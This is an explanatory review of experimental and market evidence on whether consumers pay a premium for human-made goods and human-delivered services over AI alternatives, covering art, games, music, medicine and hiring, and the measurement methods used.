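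Asking AI-simulated buyers instead of people is cheaper but riskier. *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test in which simulated buyers valued a chocolate product about 86 per cent more highly than real people did. For a glass bottle, their average valuation was only 3 per cent too high, but the spread of valuations differed enough to change the best price. Language models also learn from text written before most of the relevant services existed, so they can't replace new data on the human premium.

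#### From premiums to pay

Even if researchers measure demand perfectly, they can't use it alone to predict what workers earn. In the worked example, if there are only enough doctors to see 31 of every 100 patients, clinics can charge 50 dollars extra for a doctor, and the surcharges total 1,550 dollars. If there are enough doctors for 69 patients, the surcharge falls to 10 dollars and the total to 690, although patients value doctors as much as before. People who lose other jobs may crowd into human-in-the-loop services, so researchers also need to count possible providers.

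Clinics may also keep part of the surcharge as profit. To find out how much, researchers would have to match prices with payroll records, which a survey of buyers can't provide.

### Making people pay

People in a choice experiment usually pay nothing, so they may exaggerate how much they value human involvement. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found that readers who said they would pay more for human writing did not offer more for it. Economists therefore prefer methods in which people spend real money and do best by being honest.

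#### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published this procedure in 1964. In *Creative destruction*, buyers try a basic computer game and an improved version of it, then state the highest price they would pay to play the improved one. A spinner picks a random price between $0 and $1. If the random price is below the buyer's stated price, the buyer pays the random price and plays the improved game. Otherwise the buyer pays nothing and plays the basic game.

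The spinner sets the amount to pay, and the stated price affects only whether the buyer gets the improved game. Someone who values the game at 60 cents might have to pay 70 if they state 80, or miss the chance to buy it for 50 if they state 40. Stating 60 avoids both mistakes.

The procedure works only if people understand this, and many need practice. *Creative destruction* had participants practise on two basic games and excluded those who got more than three comprehension questions wrong. The one-dollar limit is a more serious problem for testing Imas's claim. Someone who would pay 3 dollars can't say so, and the buyers who would pay the highest premiums are the ones who would keep human workers employed once human time became expensive.

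Abel and Johnson's participants could offer up to 50 cents to finish a story, or up to six minutes of typing work. People who offered more money tended to offer more time, but the correlation was only 0.5. Offers of time are a useful check because readers with little money may have plenty of time. However, the sliders for making offers started in the middle, which may have pulled answers towards the midpoint.

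#### Second-price auctions

The highest bidder wins a second-price auction but pays only the second-highest bid. If four people bid 7, 5, 4 and 2 pounds for a print, the person who bid 7 gets it for 5. As with the spinner, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you.

*Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a planned experiment of this kind. Bidders in groups of four each have 12 pounds and bid on ten art prints or ten mugs with haiku on them. They don't find out who won until the end, when a random draw decides which of the ten auctions counts. The researchers explain why honest bids are best and give everyone a practice exercise. Each bidder sees only human-made or only AI-made items, which makes it harder to guess the purpose of the study and bid to please the researchers.

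With the planned 252 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 58 pence, but it could easily miss a smaller premium. Small premiums matter for cheap goods that people buy often, because a few pence on every purchase can add up to a lot of income for workers.

#### Price lists

In a price list, people see a series of prices and mark the highest they would pay. *Valuing AI Art* uses a list from 0 to 15 pounds, in one-pound steps, to choose its prints before the auctions. Lists are easier to understand than auctions, but they are coarse. Someone who values an AI print at 7.10 pounds and a human one at 7.90 would mark 7 for both. People may also take the list's range as a hint about the item's worth. The answers in this plan are hypothetical, though researchers can make a list binding by drawing one of its prices at random.

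All these methods suit small items that researchers can hand over immediately. For services, a clinic whose software was as safe as its doctors could randomly vary the surcharge patients pay to see a doctor instead. This would measure demand for visits at real prices, and the clinic could repeat the test for years.

### Separating taste from beliefs about quality

Patients may want a doctor for the company or for accuracy, and only the taste for company supports Imas's argument. Researchers can separate the two by randomly assigning people to groups, or arms, that get different information. In the invented example below, patients get their results in a text conversation with a doctor or with software:

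| Arm | What patients would pay for the doctor | What they would pay for the software | Doctor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: patients don't know which is which | 40 dollars | 46 dollars | −6 dollars |
| Disclosed: patients know which is which | 62 dollars | 44 dollars | +18 dollars |
| Disclosed, with proof that both are equally accurate | 58 dollars | 48 dollars | +10 dollars |

In the blind arm, patients prefer the software by 6 dollars, perhaps because it explains things more clearly. Disclosure shifts the difference by 24 dollars in the doctor's favour. Telling patients that both are equally accurate removes 8 dollars of that shift, so that part came from beliefs about quality. The remaining 16 dollars are the human premium, though part of it may reflect a wish for someone who can answer for mistakes. To isolate the preference for human company, researchers could add an arm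 in which the clinic accepts the same legal liability for both.

Disclosure can also make people value the human version more or the machine version less. In work described by MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found that people favoured human-made content when they knew its source but expressed no aversion to AI-generated content. The distinction matters for forecasts because a liking for people might outlast a dislike of machines, which may fade as people get used to them.

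A blind arm is useful only if people can't tell the versions apart. *Creative destruction* checked this by asking blind buyers how likely it was that a person had designed each game. They put the probability at 58 per cent for human games and 59 per cent for AI games. Buyers in the disclosed arms correctly remembered who had designed 93 per cent of the games, so they had noticed the labels. They had also tried each game before naming a price, which left little room for mistaken beliefs about its quality. Some learned that the designer would receive the money, and others that their payment would not affect the designer's pay, which tests whether buyers want to support a person's income.

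*Valuing AI Art* runs the blind stage in advance. People guess whether unlabelled images are human or AI work, and the researchers keep only images for which the average guess doesn't differ significantly from 50 per cent. They then match human and AI images that people value about equally without labels. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes any work that looks unmistakably human, which may be the work whose maker matters most to buyers. An average guess of 50 per cent could also come from people who were certain but disagreed.

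Abel and Johnson avoided the problem by giving everyone the same story, written by GPT-4, and falsely telling half the readers that it was by the author Jason Brown. Only the label differed. This approach doesn't work for face-to-face care, because a patient can see whether a doctor is in the room. Researchers studying that care have to tell people how accurate each version is, and some patients won't believe it.

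### Prices people already pay

Spending records avoid artificial settings and hypothetical answers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses the card payments of 174 million American consumers to estimate demand for paid AI services, and finds that customers switch providers more often around major model releases. Economists could use such records to check whether households that start paying for AI then spend less on tutors or therapists. But card data can't show whether people cared that a person served them.

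*Human or Robot?* comes closer to isolating the human premium, because it studies deliveries for which customers can choose a robot or a person, but the robot may be slower or arrive at a less convenient place. Restaurants with waiters may likewise serve better food than those with ordering screens, so the price difference isn't necessarily a pure human premium.

A single price difference also gives only a limit on each buyer's premium. If 31 per cent of patients pay 50 dollars extra for a doctor, each of them is willing to pay at least that much, but some might stop at 51 dollars and others at 500. To learn more, researchers need prices that change for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a random surcharge or a new tax on one version.

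### Goods that nobody has invented yet

Patel objected to Imas's proposal because many fully automated goods don't exist yet, so nobody can measure how much people will want them. Imas agreed. In the worked example, 31 per cent of patients chose a doctor who cost 50 dollars more than the software. If inventors add such a good, a machine service that costs the same as the old software but that patients value 37.50 dollars more, the logit formula predicts that about three quarters of patients will choose the new service and only 8 per cent the doctor.

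The formula also assumes that the new service takes the same proportion of customers from the doctor as from the old software. A service designed to imitate a doctor's warmth would probably take a larger proportion from the doctor. The new good may also have nothing to do with medicine. In a choice experiment, the option "None" stands for everything else people can do with their money today, and Trammell expects the alternatives to become far better.

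Researchers can study situations that resemble the future in some respect. They can't ask about a figure like $37.50 in a survey in advance, because nobody can describe the service to respondents.

Comparing lottery winners with losers shows what extra income does, because the two groups differ mainly by luck, whereas rich and poor people usually also differ in education, work and family background. If winners spend a larger share of their money on human services than losers do, that would support Imas's income effect. But winners still choose among today's goods, and many may spend the prize on a house.

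Very rich people can already buy almost any automated product. Imas cites American survey data for 2022, in which the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but much more than that on eating out, entertainment and education. However, most of the richest fifth are far less wealthy than billionaires, and restaurant bills also pay for rent and ingredients. A study of the very rich would have to include what they save and invest, because Patel worries that most of their wealth never reaches a human worker.

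Repeated panels, in which researchers give the same people the same choices every year, come closest to testing the effect of new goods. If the premium for a human therapist falls after a much better AI therapist appears, Trammell's mechanism is at work. Following the same people matters because a new product's customers change over time. The University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge* reports that early British subscribers to AI tools earned 70 per cent more than the average worker, while recent new subscribers earn 30 per cent more. A survey of current subscribers could not separate this change in who subscribes from a change in tastes.

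Long-run price changes are useful because, as Patel noted, demand usually responds more to price in the long run than in the short run. A client whose therapist doubles the fee may stay for a month but leave within a year. A one-off experiment would therefore tend to underestimate the elasticity of substitution and make human work look safer than it is. Comin and colleagues' estimates cover decades, but for most of that time machines couldn't provide the services they studied. Live music is a better guide because recordings have been a cheap alternative for more than a century, although people make the recordings too.

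Trammell's forecast is most sensitive to how quickly AI will invent new goods, but even the best panel can only measure the effect of goods that have already appeared.

### How to read the results

No single number would settle the dispute, but some combinations would favour one side:

| Possible result | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| Few buyers pay extra for a person once they know that quality and liability are the same | The standard task models, in which labour's share falls towards zero after full automation |
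| Buyers pay a premium, but it shrinks year after year as they get used to AI | The standard models, because much of today's preference was caution |
| Buyers pay a premium, but spending on human time falls as it becomes 10 and then 100 times dearer | Trammell's view that the preference only slows the fall |
| Spending on human time holds up at those prices, but falls when major new automated goods appear | Trammell's view that new goods draw money away from people |
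| Spending on human time holds up at those prices and after new goods appear, and rises with income among lottery winners | Imas's view that human work stays a substantial part of the economy |
| Buyers insist on a person but only for a minute or two | Human jobs survive, but with a small labour share |
| Buyers pay large premiums, but most of the money goes to firms | Human-in-the-loop services thrive while the labour share falls |
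| Buyers pay large premiums, but most of the money goes to a few stars | Trammell's warning that the labour share could hold up while typical workers lose |

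## Do people pay more for products made by people?

Most experiments on the human premium use goods, because researchers can show everyone the same picture or story and change only what they say about its maker. People usually rate a work lower when they believe AI made it, but they don't reliably pay less for it.

### Ratings and beliefs

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 people judged creative writing. Participants rated a piece lower when they believed an AI model had written it, which the researchers attribute to the writing seeming less authentic. The drop persisted across several kinds of writing and ways of rating it, and methods that earlier research had suggested for reducing it didn't work.

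Participants also rated writing lower when they believed the author had help from AI. This complicates Imas's argument, because in many relational jobs AI would do most of the work and a person would do the last part. The premium for that last part could be much smaller than the premium for a product a person made alone.

C. Blaine Horton Jr., Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found that participants valued art with an AI label 62 per cent lower than art with a human label, according to Columbia Business School. Participants only estimated the art's value and didn't have to buy any. The bias was weaker when they didn't have to compare the two kinds of art directly. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes a similar preference and suggests that people find art beautiful partly because someone put time and effort into it.

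People may also assume that whatever they like was made by a human. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes a study of 9,152 people who judged 50 pictures and could not reliably tell AI art from human art. They were 22 percentage points more likely to call their favourite picture human-made than their general habits and the picture's appearance would predict. This held for all 50 pictures, whether a person or AI had made them. AI pictures were slightly overrepresented among the favourites, and participants rated AI poems higher than human ones. People who disliked AI art chose fewer AI pictures as favourites, but were more likely to believe that the ones they chose were human.

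Someone who prefers human art can still buy AI pictures without knowing it. A preference for human work supports human workers only if buyers can find out who made what, which requires labels they can trust.

### Handmade and exclusive goods

Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer found in *The Handmade Effect* (2015) that people are more attracted to a product if they believe someone made it by hand. They attributed this to the love that buyers imagine the maker put into it. Abel and Johnson also note that handmade goods sell for more than machine-made ones that work equally well. But factories employ people too, so the handmade premium compares two kinds of human work and doesn't measure what buyers would pay to avoid a product that no person had worked on.

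Armin Granulo, Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni tested preferences for human and machine work in four studies, published in 2021 and described by Knowledge at Wharton. In one, participants chose between human-made and machine-made glasses that cost the same. They preferred machine-made lenses, which they expected to be more uniform, but overwhelmingly preferred human-made frames, because they wanted their frames to be unusual. In another, participants imagined having a tattoo applied or removed by either a person or a robot under human supervision, knowing that the results would be identical. They preferred the person in both cases, but were much more open to a robot removing a tattoo than applying one.

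Puntoni argues that people want a human maker when a product expresses something about who they are, such as glasses frames but not lenses. Puntoni expects the preference to last, and perhaps to grow as machines do more. However, the glasses cost the same whoever made them, so that study measured which version people preferred, not how much extra they would pay for it. In the tattoo study, a person supervised the robot, so both options had a human in the loop.

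#### Having what others can't

Imas's own experiments test the idea that people want a thing more when others want it and can't have it. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, offered to sell 118 people a custom T-shirt for real money under the random-price rule. In some sessions everyone could buy. In others, the experimenter rolled a die in front of the group and barred one to three people from buying. People were willing to pay a median of $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people couldn't.

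In auctions of the same kind of shirt, in which 274 people took part, barring two out of every six people from bidding at random raised the average bid by nearly 60 per cent, even though this left fewer bidders. The effect was much weaker when the experimenter barred the people who wanted the shirt least. This supports the theory, since beating people who don't care for the prize gives little satisfaction.

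Imas wrote in the April essay that willingness to pay "roughly doubled", which is true of the median in the T-shirt experiment. In a later experiment, 100 people made offers online for a print of a painting, and the median offer rose by 50 per cent when they knew that only 60 of them would be able to buy one. The online experiment is the better guide, because participants were anonymous and stated a price for both situations before a coin toss decided which one counted.

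None of these experiments compared human and machine makers, and a factory can also make things exclusive by producing only a few. Imas links exclusivity to human work through a newer experiment, run with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. The researchers varied how much AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy raised the value of human art by 44 per cent and that of AI art by 21 per cent. Imas attributes the difference to AI work feeling reproducible even when only one copy exists.

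These percentages don't show which print people would pay more for. Suppose people would pay 10 dollars for one of many copies of either a human picture or an AI picture. The only copy of the human picture would then be worth 14.40 and the only copy of the AI picture 12.10, so the human artist would earn a premium of 2.30. But if people would pay 12 dollars for an ordinary copy of the AI picture, the only copy would be worth 14.52, and the human artist would earn no premium. The experiment supports the claim that exclusivity raises the price of human work by a larger percentage, but not the claim that buyers prefer human work in general.

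### Songs, stories and prints

In one of three music studies by Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), people would pay less to listen to a song when they knew that AI had made it. Listeners heard human or AI songs, and only some of them were told which. On average they were more likely to want to hear the AI songs again, but knowing that AI had made a song weakened that wish. Pop listeners accounted for most of the effect of disclosure. In another of the studies, which used only electronic dance music, an AI label didn't lower the ratings of songs or playlists. Pop fans may care more about who is singing, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

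Abel and Johnson measured both ratings and payments in an experiment where 654 people read the same GPT-4 story, which half of them believed Jason Brown had written. Readers who knew AI wrote it rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, enough to move a story from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. But they offered only 0.2 cents less to read the ending, out of an average of about 18 cents, and were willing to do almost exactly as much typing for it.

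These results conflict less than they seem to. In the same data, a story rated one standard deviation higher went with an extra 4.8 cents in payment, so the difference in ratings would predict a payment difference of only about 1.3 cents. The experiment was too imprecise to rule out a gap of up to roughly 2.5 cents, so it could have missed a small human premium.

Some 37 per cent of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Of these, 81 per cent found it more meaningful and 64 per cent cared about writers' livelihoods. Yet participants offered about the same amount of money and time for a story's ending when they thought AI had written it, even though they rated the story half a standard deviation lower. One reason may be that Abel and Johnson interrupted the story halfway before asking for offers. By then readers probably wanted to know what happened, and people who would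 never start an AI story had no chance to refuse it.

Auctions of art also produced no clear premium for human work. In their 2024 plan for *Valuing AI Art*, Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker planned to sell small prints to 240 students at Newcastle University. Each student would bid on ten prints, all by people or all by AI, and half of the students would learn which. The researchers predicted that an AI label would lower bids and a human label would raise them. Their 2025 paper gives the result in its title, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*.

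With 60 students in each group and the spread of bids the researchers later reported, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about £1.20 or more, so it could have missed a modest premium.

*A Silver Lining?* (2026), the follow-up from Hamburg University of Technology, came out in July with Timo Heinrich as an additional author. It grew out of the planned auctions of prints and haiku mugs, for which the researchers planned to recruit 1,068 British adults instead of students. They again predicted lower bids for AI work. The title turns the earlier conclusion into a question, but that alone is not evidence of a premium.

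For *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned logos, watercolour landscapes and charcoal drawings of animals, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make new pictures based on them. Participants rated the AI pictures as more creative and bid more for the AI landscapes, apparently because they looked better. The higher bids are therefore evidence about the quality of the pictures more than about whether buyers care who made them. The AI pictures also started from human ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine could replace the artist entirely.

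### Computer games

The most direct test of a human premium is *Creative destruction*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. It involved 1,025 people in the United States and more than 1,600 computer games, with real payments throughout.

In the first stage, 296 amateurs each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and sent three messages to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the game each time. A group of 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and content creators, did the same. For the AI games, a language model wrote one message with ideas for improving the plain game, and the same coding agent carried them out. The model could not test or revise the result, which put the AI at a disadvantage.

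AI therefore wrote the code for every game, and the only difference was whether a person or a model supplied the ideas. The person's role resembles that of Imas's doctor, who keeps one task after software takes over the rest, but here the task is creative direction instead of conversation.

The amateurs also served as buyers, along with 549 people who only bought. In the amateurs' study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI game for at least a minute instead of the plain game, and 37 cents to play an amateur's game. Buyers also offered less for professionals' games than for AI games, though the gap was smaller. They rated the AI games as more fun, more polished and more creative. One reason may be that the AI supplied more ideas. Amateurs wrote about 60 words per game and professionals 89, while the AI's single message averaged 235.

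Before seeing the AI's idea, amateur human designers predicted that their own games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. After reading it, both groups predicted that the AI's would fetch more. People made better games after watching the AI design one, but buyers still offered less for these games than for the AI's. The AI also led among the most highly valued games, where a few brilliant human designers might have stood out.

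#### What the labels changed

Even though the AI's games were better, buyers might have paid extra for a game if they had known a person designed it. If buyers valued human involvement for its own sake, the AI's lead should have been smaller among those who knew who had designed each game than among those who didn't.

| | AI's lead, designer hidden | AI's lead, designer disclosed | Implied human premium | Range that fits the data |
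|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers and games | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents | 0.8 cents | −5 to +7 cents |
| Amateurs' study only | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents | 4.3 cents | −4 to +13 cents |

The last column is a 95 per cent range, worked out from the p-values in the paper. Both estimates of the premium are close to zero, and neither differs significantly from it. But across all buyers, the data also fit a premium of up to about 7 cents, which would be nearly a fifth of the average price of a human game and would just cancel the AI's lead. The paper's statement that consumers "do not intrinsically prefer human-made products" is therefore a little too strong, because the experiment rules out a large premium for these games but not a moderate one.

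Several features of the study should have favoured human work. The amateurs had just designed games themselves, so they knew how much effort it took, and they belonged to the same group as the people they were buying from. Rivalry between designers might have cancelled this sympathy, but the 549 people who only bought games were not rivals, and they showed no sign of a premium either. Telling some of them that the human designer would receive the amount they offered made no difference, although nearly two thirds of Abel and Johnson's participants who preferred human writing gave writers' livelihoods as a reason.

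The label may have lowered offers for the human games, because it told buyers that a participant had designed the game "with an AI", and the creative-writing experiments found that AI help lowers ratings too. In the amateurs' study, labelling was associated with offers about 8 cents lower for AI games and about 3 cents lower for human ones. The 3-cent difference could easily be chance, but the pattern fits a mild dislike of AI that affected both kinds of game. A game made without AI might have earned a premium, but it would be a poor model of human work in a highly automated economy.

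The experiment has more serious limits. Buyers played for about a minute and could offer at most a dollar, so they had little reason to care who the designer was. They knew the designer only as "another participant" and would never meet that person. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that buyers who know the maker might show a preference for human work that a label doesn't bring out. They think their results apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books.

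### Why the results differ

Whether participants paid real money doesn't fully explain why some experiments find a premium and others don't, since the T-shirt buyers did pay and still offered much more for exclusivity. Hypothetical questions probably exaggerate the preference for human makers, as Abel and Johnson's results suggest, but the type of good also matters.

Uniqueness has the best evidence behind it. The T-shirts were scarce and the art prints in Mandel and Imas's experiment gained value as single copies, whereas anyone can copy a story or a game without limit. The difference also affects how much work a premium supports. If a designer wants 20 dollars for an hour spent on a game as good as the AI's, 10 buyers would each have to pay a premium of 2 dollars, but 10,000 buyers would each have to pay only a fifth of a cent. A tiny preference for people could therefore keep a human designer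 in work, but one designer could serve every buyer. A tailor who makes each suit separately needs a much larger premium per sale, but each extra sale creates more work. Imas's argument therefore holds only if buyers will pay much more for human work that can't be copied.

Physical form alone seems less important. Lane, Pickard and Walker sold physical prints and found that buyers were indifferent to whether a person or a machine made the art. But a print is a copy that the artist never touched. People might pay more for an original painting by a person, though the experiments haven't compared one with an equally good original by a machine.

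Symbolic use could explain why people prefer human-made frames and tattoos but not human-made games. Nobody else sees which game someone plays for a minute in an online study. Abel and Johnson's participants also made their offers in private, and they point out that people might pay more for human writing if others could see them do it. A book on a shelf or a haiku on a mug can impress visitors. If this explanation is right, the preference for human-made products is limited, because much of what people buy, from electricity to lenses, has no symbolic use.

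A known maker can add value to a product even when a machine does the work. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) found that people preferred AI images whose prompts named an artist, and would pay more for products that carried them. AFP's *Christie's first AI art auction sees hits... and plenty of misses* (2025) reported that an animation by the well-known digital artist Refik Anadol sold for $277,200, while 14 of the 34 lots failed to sell or went for less than the minimum estimate. Buyers seem to pay for the name as much as for the human work. That helps artists who are already famous, but an AI company could also use a famous artist's name without employing the artist.

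Naming a human author doesn't always make people willing to pay more, however. All of Abel and Johnson's readers saw a short biography of Jason Brown, but those who believed Brown had written the story offered almost the same amount to read its ending as those who knew AI had written it. Perhaps a stranger's biography creates too little attachment. If so, the premium depends on a connection that takes time to form, and short experiments with strangers will miss it.

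### Sales after AI arrived

Market data cover longer periods and larger sums, but they can't separate a preference for human-made products from everything else that changes when AI arrives. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace that began to allow AI work if it was labelled. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in sales in the parts of the market affected by the policy with the change elsewhere. Sales rose but human creators lost ground, according to Waikar's (2025) summary, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*.

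Buyers on this platform could see which images came from AI, so any preference they had for human work was too weak to protect human creators. But many people probably buy such images to illustrate a web page or an advertisement, which makes the images more like lenses than frames. The result may not apply to art that people hang at home.

AI coding tools have let many more people build smartphone apps, and Fortune (2026) describes research by Zhang on why these apps are less popular. Zhang suggests that inexperienced people may make worse apps with AI, or that customers may look for signs of human work and avoid apps that are obviously AI-made. Only the second would be a human premium, and sales figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

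How workers are paid can also keep a premium from reaching them. Friedrichsen and colleagues report that streaming services took in 20.4 billion dollars in 2024 and paid about 70 per cent of it, roughly 14 billion, to artists and their labels according to their share of streams. If AI songs took a tenth of all streams, human musicians and their labels would lose about 1.4 billion dollars, even if most listeners preferred human music. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever songs they play, so a fan who would pay more for a human singer cannot do so through the subscription.

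## Do people pay more for services delivered by people?

A human premium should be easier to find in services than in goods, because the buyer usually deals with the person directly. Medicine has the most evidence, including several estimates of the premium in money, but nearly all of it comes from hypothetical choices. There is little evidence on other services, and in some of them people choose the machine.

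### Doctors

*Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, which Yim, Chung and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2026, reports a choice experiment with 713 adults in Hong Kong. Respondents chose between consultations that differed in provider, waiting time, length, diagnostic accuracy, follow-up and price. Depending on the specialty, they valued a visit with AI alone at 67 to 158 dollars less than a visit with a human clinician. The gap was wider where the medical risk was higher. Visits that combined AI with a clinician ranked in between.

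If a doctor's time costs 200 dollars an hour, as in the earlier examples, 67 dollars pays for 20 minutes and 158 dollars for 47 minutes. On these figures, patients would pay the full cost of a 15-minute visit with a doctor even if the software were free.

These estimated premiums are probably too high. Hong Kong respondents gave moderate weight to having a person, between 0.56 and 0.82. In a simple logit model, that means about a third of people would choose the AI if the visits were otherwise identical and cost the same. The premium is large because price had little influence on the choices, perhaps since the money was imaginary. If real patients cared twice as much about each dollar, the premium would fall to between 33 and 79 dollars.

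Yim and colleagues also found that respondents fell into three groups: pragmatic, focused on performance, and averse to AI. The AI-averse group knew the most about AI, which is some evidence that unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the preference for doctors. But it doesn't show whether people would still prefer doctors after years of good care from AI.

Ma, Liu and colleagues surveyed 1,034 members of the public and 826 health workers in mainland China in autumn 2025 for *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China*. Respondents chose between two services, or neither, for chronic disease, acute illness, cancer and sexually transmitted infection. The public preferred a doctor in person, then language model advice reviewed by a clinician, then a chatbot alone. The conference abstract does not report how much more they would pay for a human's involvement.

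Neither group liked the chatbot alone in any of the four situations. This is surprising for sexually transmitted infections, because shoppers in an earlier study preferred to buy medicine for them from a robot. Perhaps patients will accept embarrassment to get a diagnosis they trust, but not to buy medicine.

Health workers valued the doctor even more than the public did. For cancer, they gave about twice as much weight to seeing a doctor in person. They know more about what can go wrong in a consultation, but they also have jobs to protect.

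#### How much of the doctor's time would the premium buy?

Earlier experiments produced very different estimates. Zhang and colleagues' review of 27 studies includes one by Xu and colleagues in which Chinese respondents would pay 3.25 dollars more for a service from AI and a physician than from AI alone. In another, by Lewandowska and colleagues, Australians valued radiotherapy at 79 dollars more when AI assisted the staff than when it worked by itself. *Preferences for digital health services among patients with chronic kidney disease* reports that Chinese patients would pay about 53 yuan (7.50 dollars) to add a kidney specialist to a service run by a nurse.

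| Experiment | What patients pay extra for | Premium | Minutes of a doctor's time at 200 dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, consultations | A clinician instead of AI | 67 to 158 dollars | 20 to 47 |
| Australia, radiotherapy | AI that assists staff instead of working alone | 79 dollars | 24 |
| Mainland China, kidney disease | A specialist as well as a nurse | 7.50 dollars | 2 |
| Mainland China, AI health service | A physician as well as AI | 3.25 dollars | 1 |

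The largest premium is nearly 50 times the smallest. Differences in income explain part of the gap, and doctors in mainland China earn much less than 200 dollars an hour. At 40 dollars an hour, 3.25 dollars would pay for about five minutes of a doctor's time. The experiments also compare different things. The kidney patients already had a nurse, so their premium was more for a specialist's extra knowledge than for human company. They also valued AI features at about 31 yuan when these were offered in addition to the nurse.

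Ideas about fair prices may also inflate the premium. In interviews for *Using Theory-Based Frameworks to Identify Barriers, Facilitators, Expectations, and Willingness to Pay*, many Chinese participants thought fully automated consultations should be free or cheap, but found it acceptable to pay for review by a professional. If someone values an automated diagnosis at more than 10 dollars but refuses to pay that much because the software seems to cost the clinic nothing, a survey would record the refusal as a preference for doctors.

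### Company or accuracy?

Most of these experiments vary accuracy separately from the provider, but respondents may not believe the figures for the software. Accuracy matters a great deal to them. Zhang and colleagues found that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 medical uses studied. None of the 27 studies compared people's answers with what they did as patients.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, give the clearest comparison between a clinician's presence and better software. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that a booth photographs and AI initially diagnoses. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs, with all visits priced the same. The figures below show how much each feature raised a visit's chance of being chosen.

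| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician is present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI is about as good as a general practitioner | AI is worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| AI is about as good as a specialist | AI is worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI is better than a specialist | AI is worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
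| The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the AI | No approval | 11.1 |
| The Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital, has certified the AI | No certification | 11.1 |

Improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, less than the clinician adds. A visit with a clinician and AI at the level of a general practitioner would therefore do slightly better than a visit with better-than-specialist AI and no clinician.

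That result favours Imas, but respondents may have wanted the clinician to catch the AI's mistakes. The researchers didn't tell them how accurate the two would be together, so the 18.4 points don't separate the value of company from that of a second opinion. Approval and certification together added 22 points, more than the clinician did. If patients mainly want reassurance, a certificate could provide much of it without using any of a doctor's time during the visit.

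In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of patients preparing for surgery, participants preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to an AI assistant with more accurate information. This held both for those who used ChatGPT during the consultation and for those who didn't. Doubts about the AI's accuracy can't easily explain the preference, because the question stated that its information was better. But a caption in the paper swaps the labels of the two options, so the result needs to be replicated. The AI option also excluded any human contact, whereas a real hospital could offer both accurate software and a short talk with a surgeon.

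In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems. Having a person make the decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected from 30 to 10 per cent.

Applicants did not value a person more when the system made more errors, as they should have if they wanted the person mainly to correct errors. The person added 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20 per cent and 23.9 points at 30 per cent. The researchers suggest that applicants may partly value the respect that a human decision conveys. Applicants may also have thought that a person would make a better decision by taking account of their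 circumstances.

#### Who answers for mistakes

In two studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, one by Ploug and colleagues in Denmark and the other by Toh and colleagues, respondents cared more about who was responsible than about any other feature. A clinic could therefore lose part of the extra amount it can charge for human care if the software's maker accepted the same liability as a doctor.

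Chan and Cutler (2026), in *AI as Doctors*, designed an experiment that could measure how much people value seeing a human doctor. They planned to ask 2,400 people how much they would have to be paid to accept an AI consultation instead of a visit to the doctor. The scenarios vary the AI's liability for errors, its right to prescribe medicine, its score on medical licensing exams and the waiting time. They also vary whether the doctor is new or the patient's usual one, which would help to separate a preference for human doctors in general from attachment to a particular doctor.

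Chan and Cutler start from a random price and adjust it after each answer, because people who see a full list of prices tend to pick one near the middle. The choices are hypothetical. Chan and Cutler planned to end the survey in July 2026, but their trial registry entry, last updated in April, still listed the study as in development. No results appear to be public.

Clients may pay for human lawyers more because of the money at stake than because they want to deal with a person. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models clients who choose between an expensive firm and a cheaper one and may forbid either to use AI. If the expensive firm's work raises the expected result by 1 per cent of the value of the case, it is worth 100,000 dollars in a dispute over 10 million, but only 1,000 dollars in a dispute over 100,000. Clients with valuable cases may therefore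 be more willing to pay high fees and less willing to allow AI. Clients could then pay high prices for legal work without AI even if none of them cared about dealing with a person, and those prices would fall once clients trusted the software.

### Therapists, teachers and carers

Researchers know more about why people want a human therapist than about how much they would pay for one. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) asked university students and a national sample whether they intended to seek help from a therapist.

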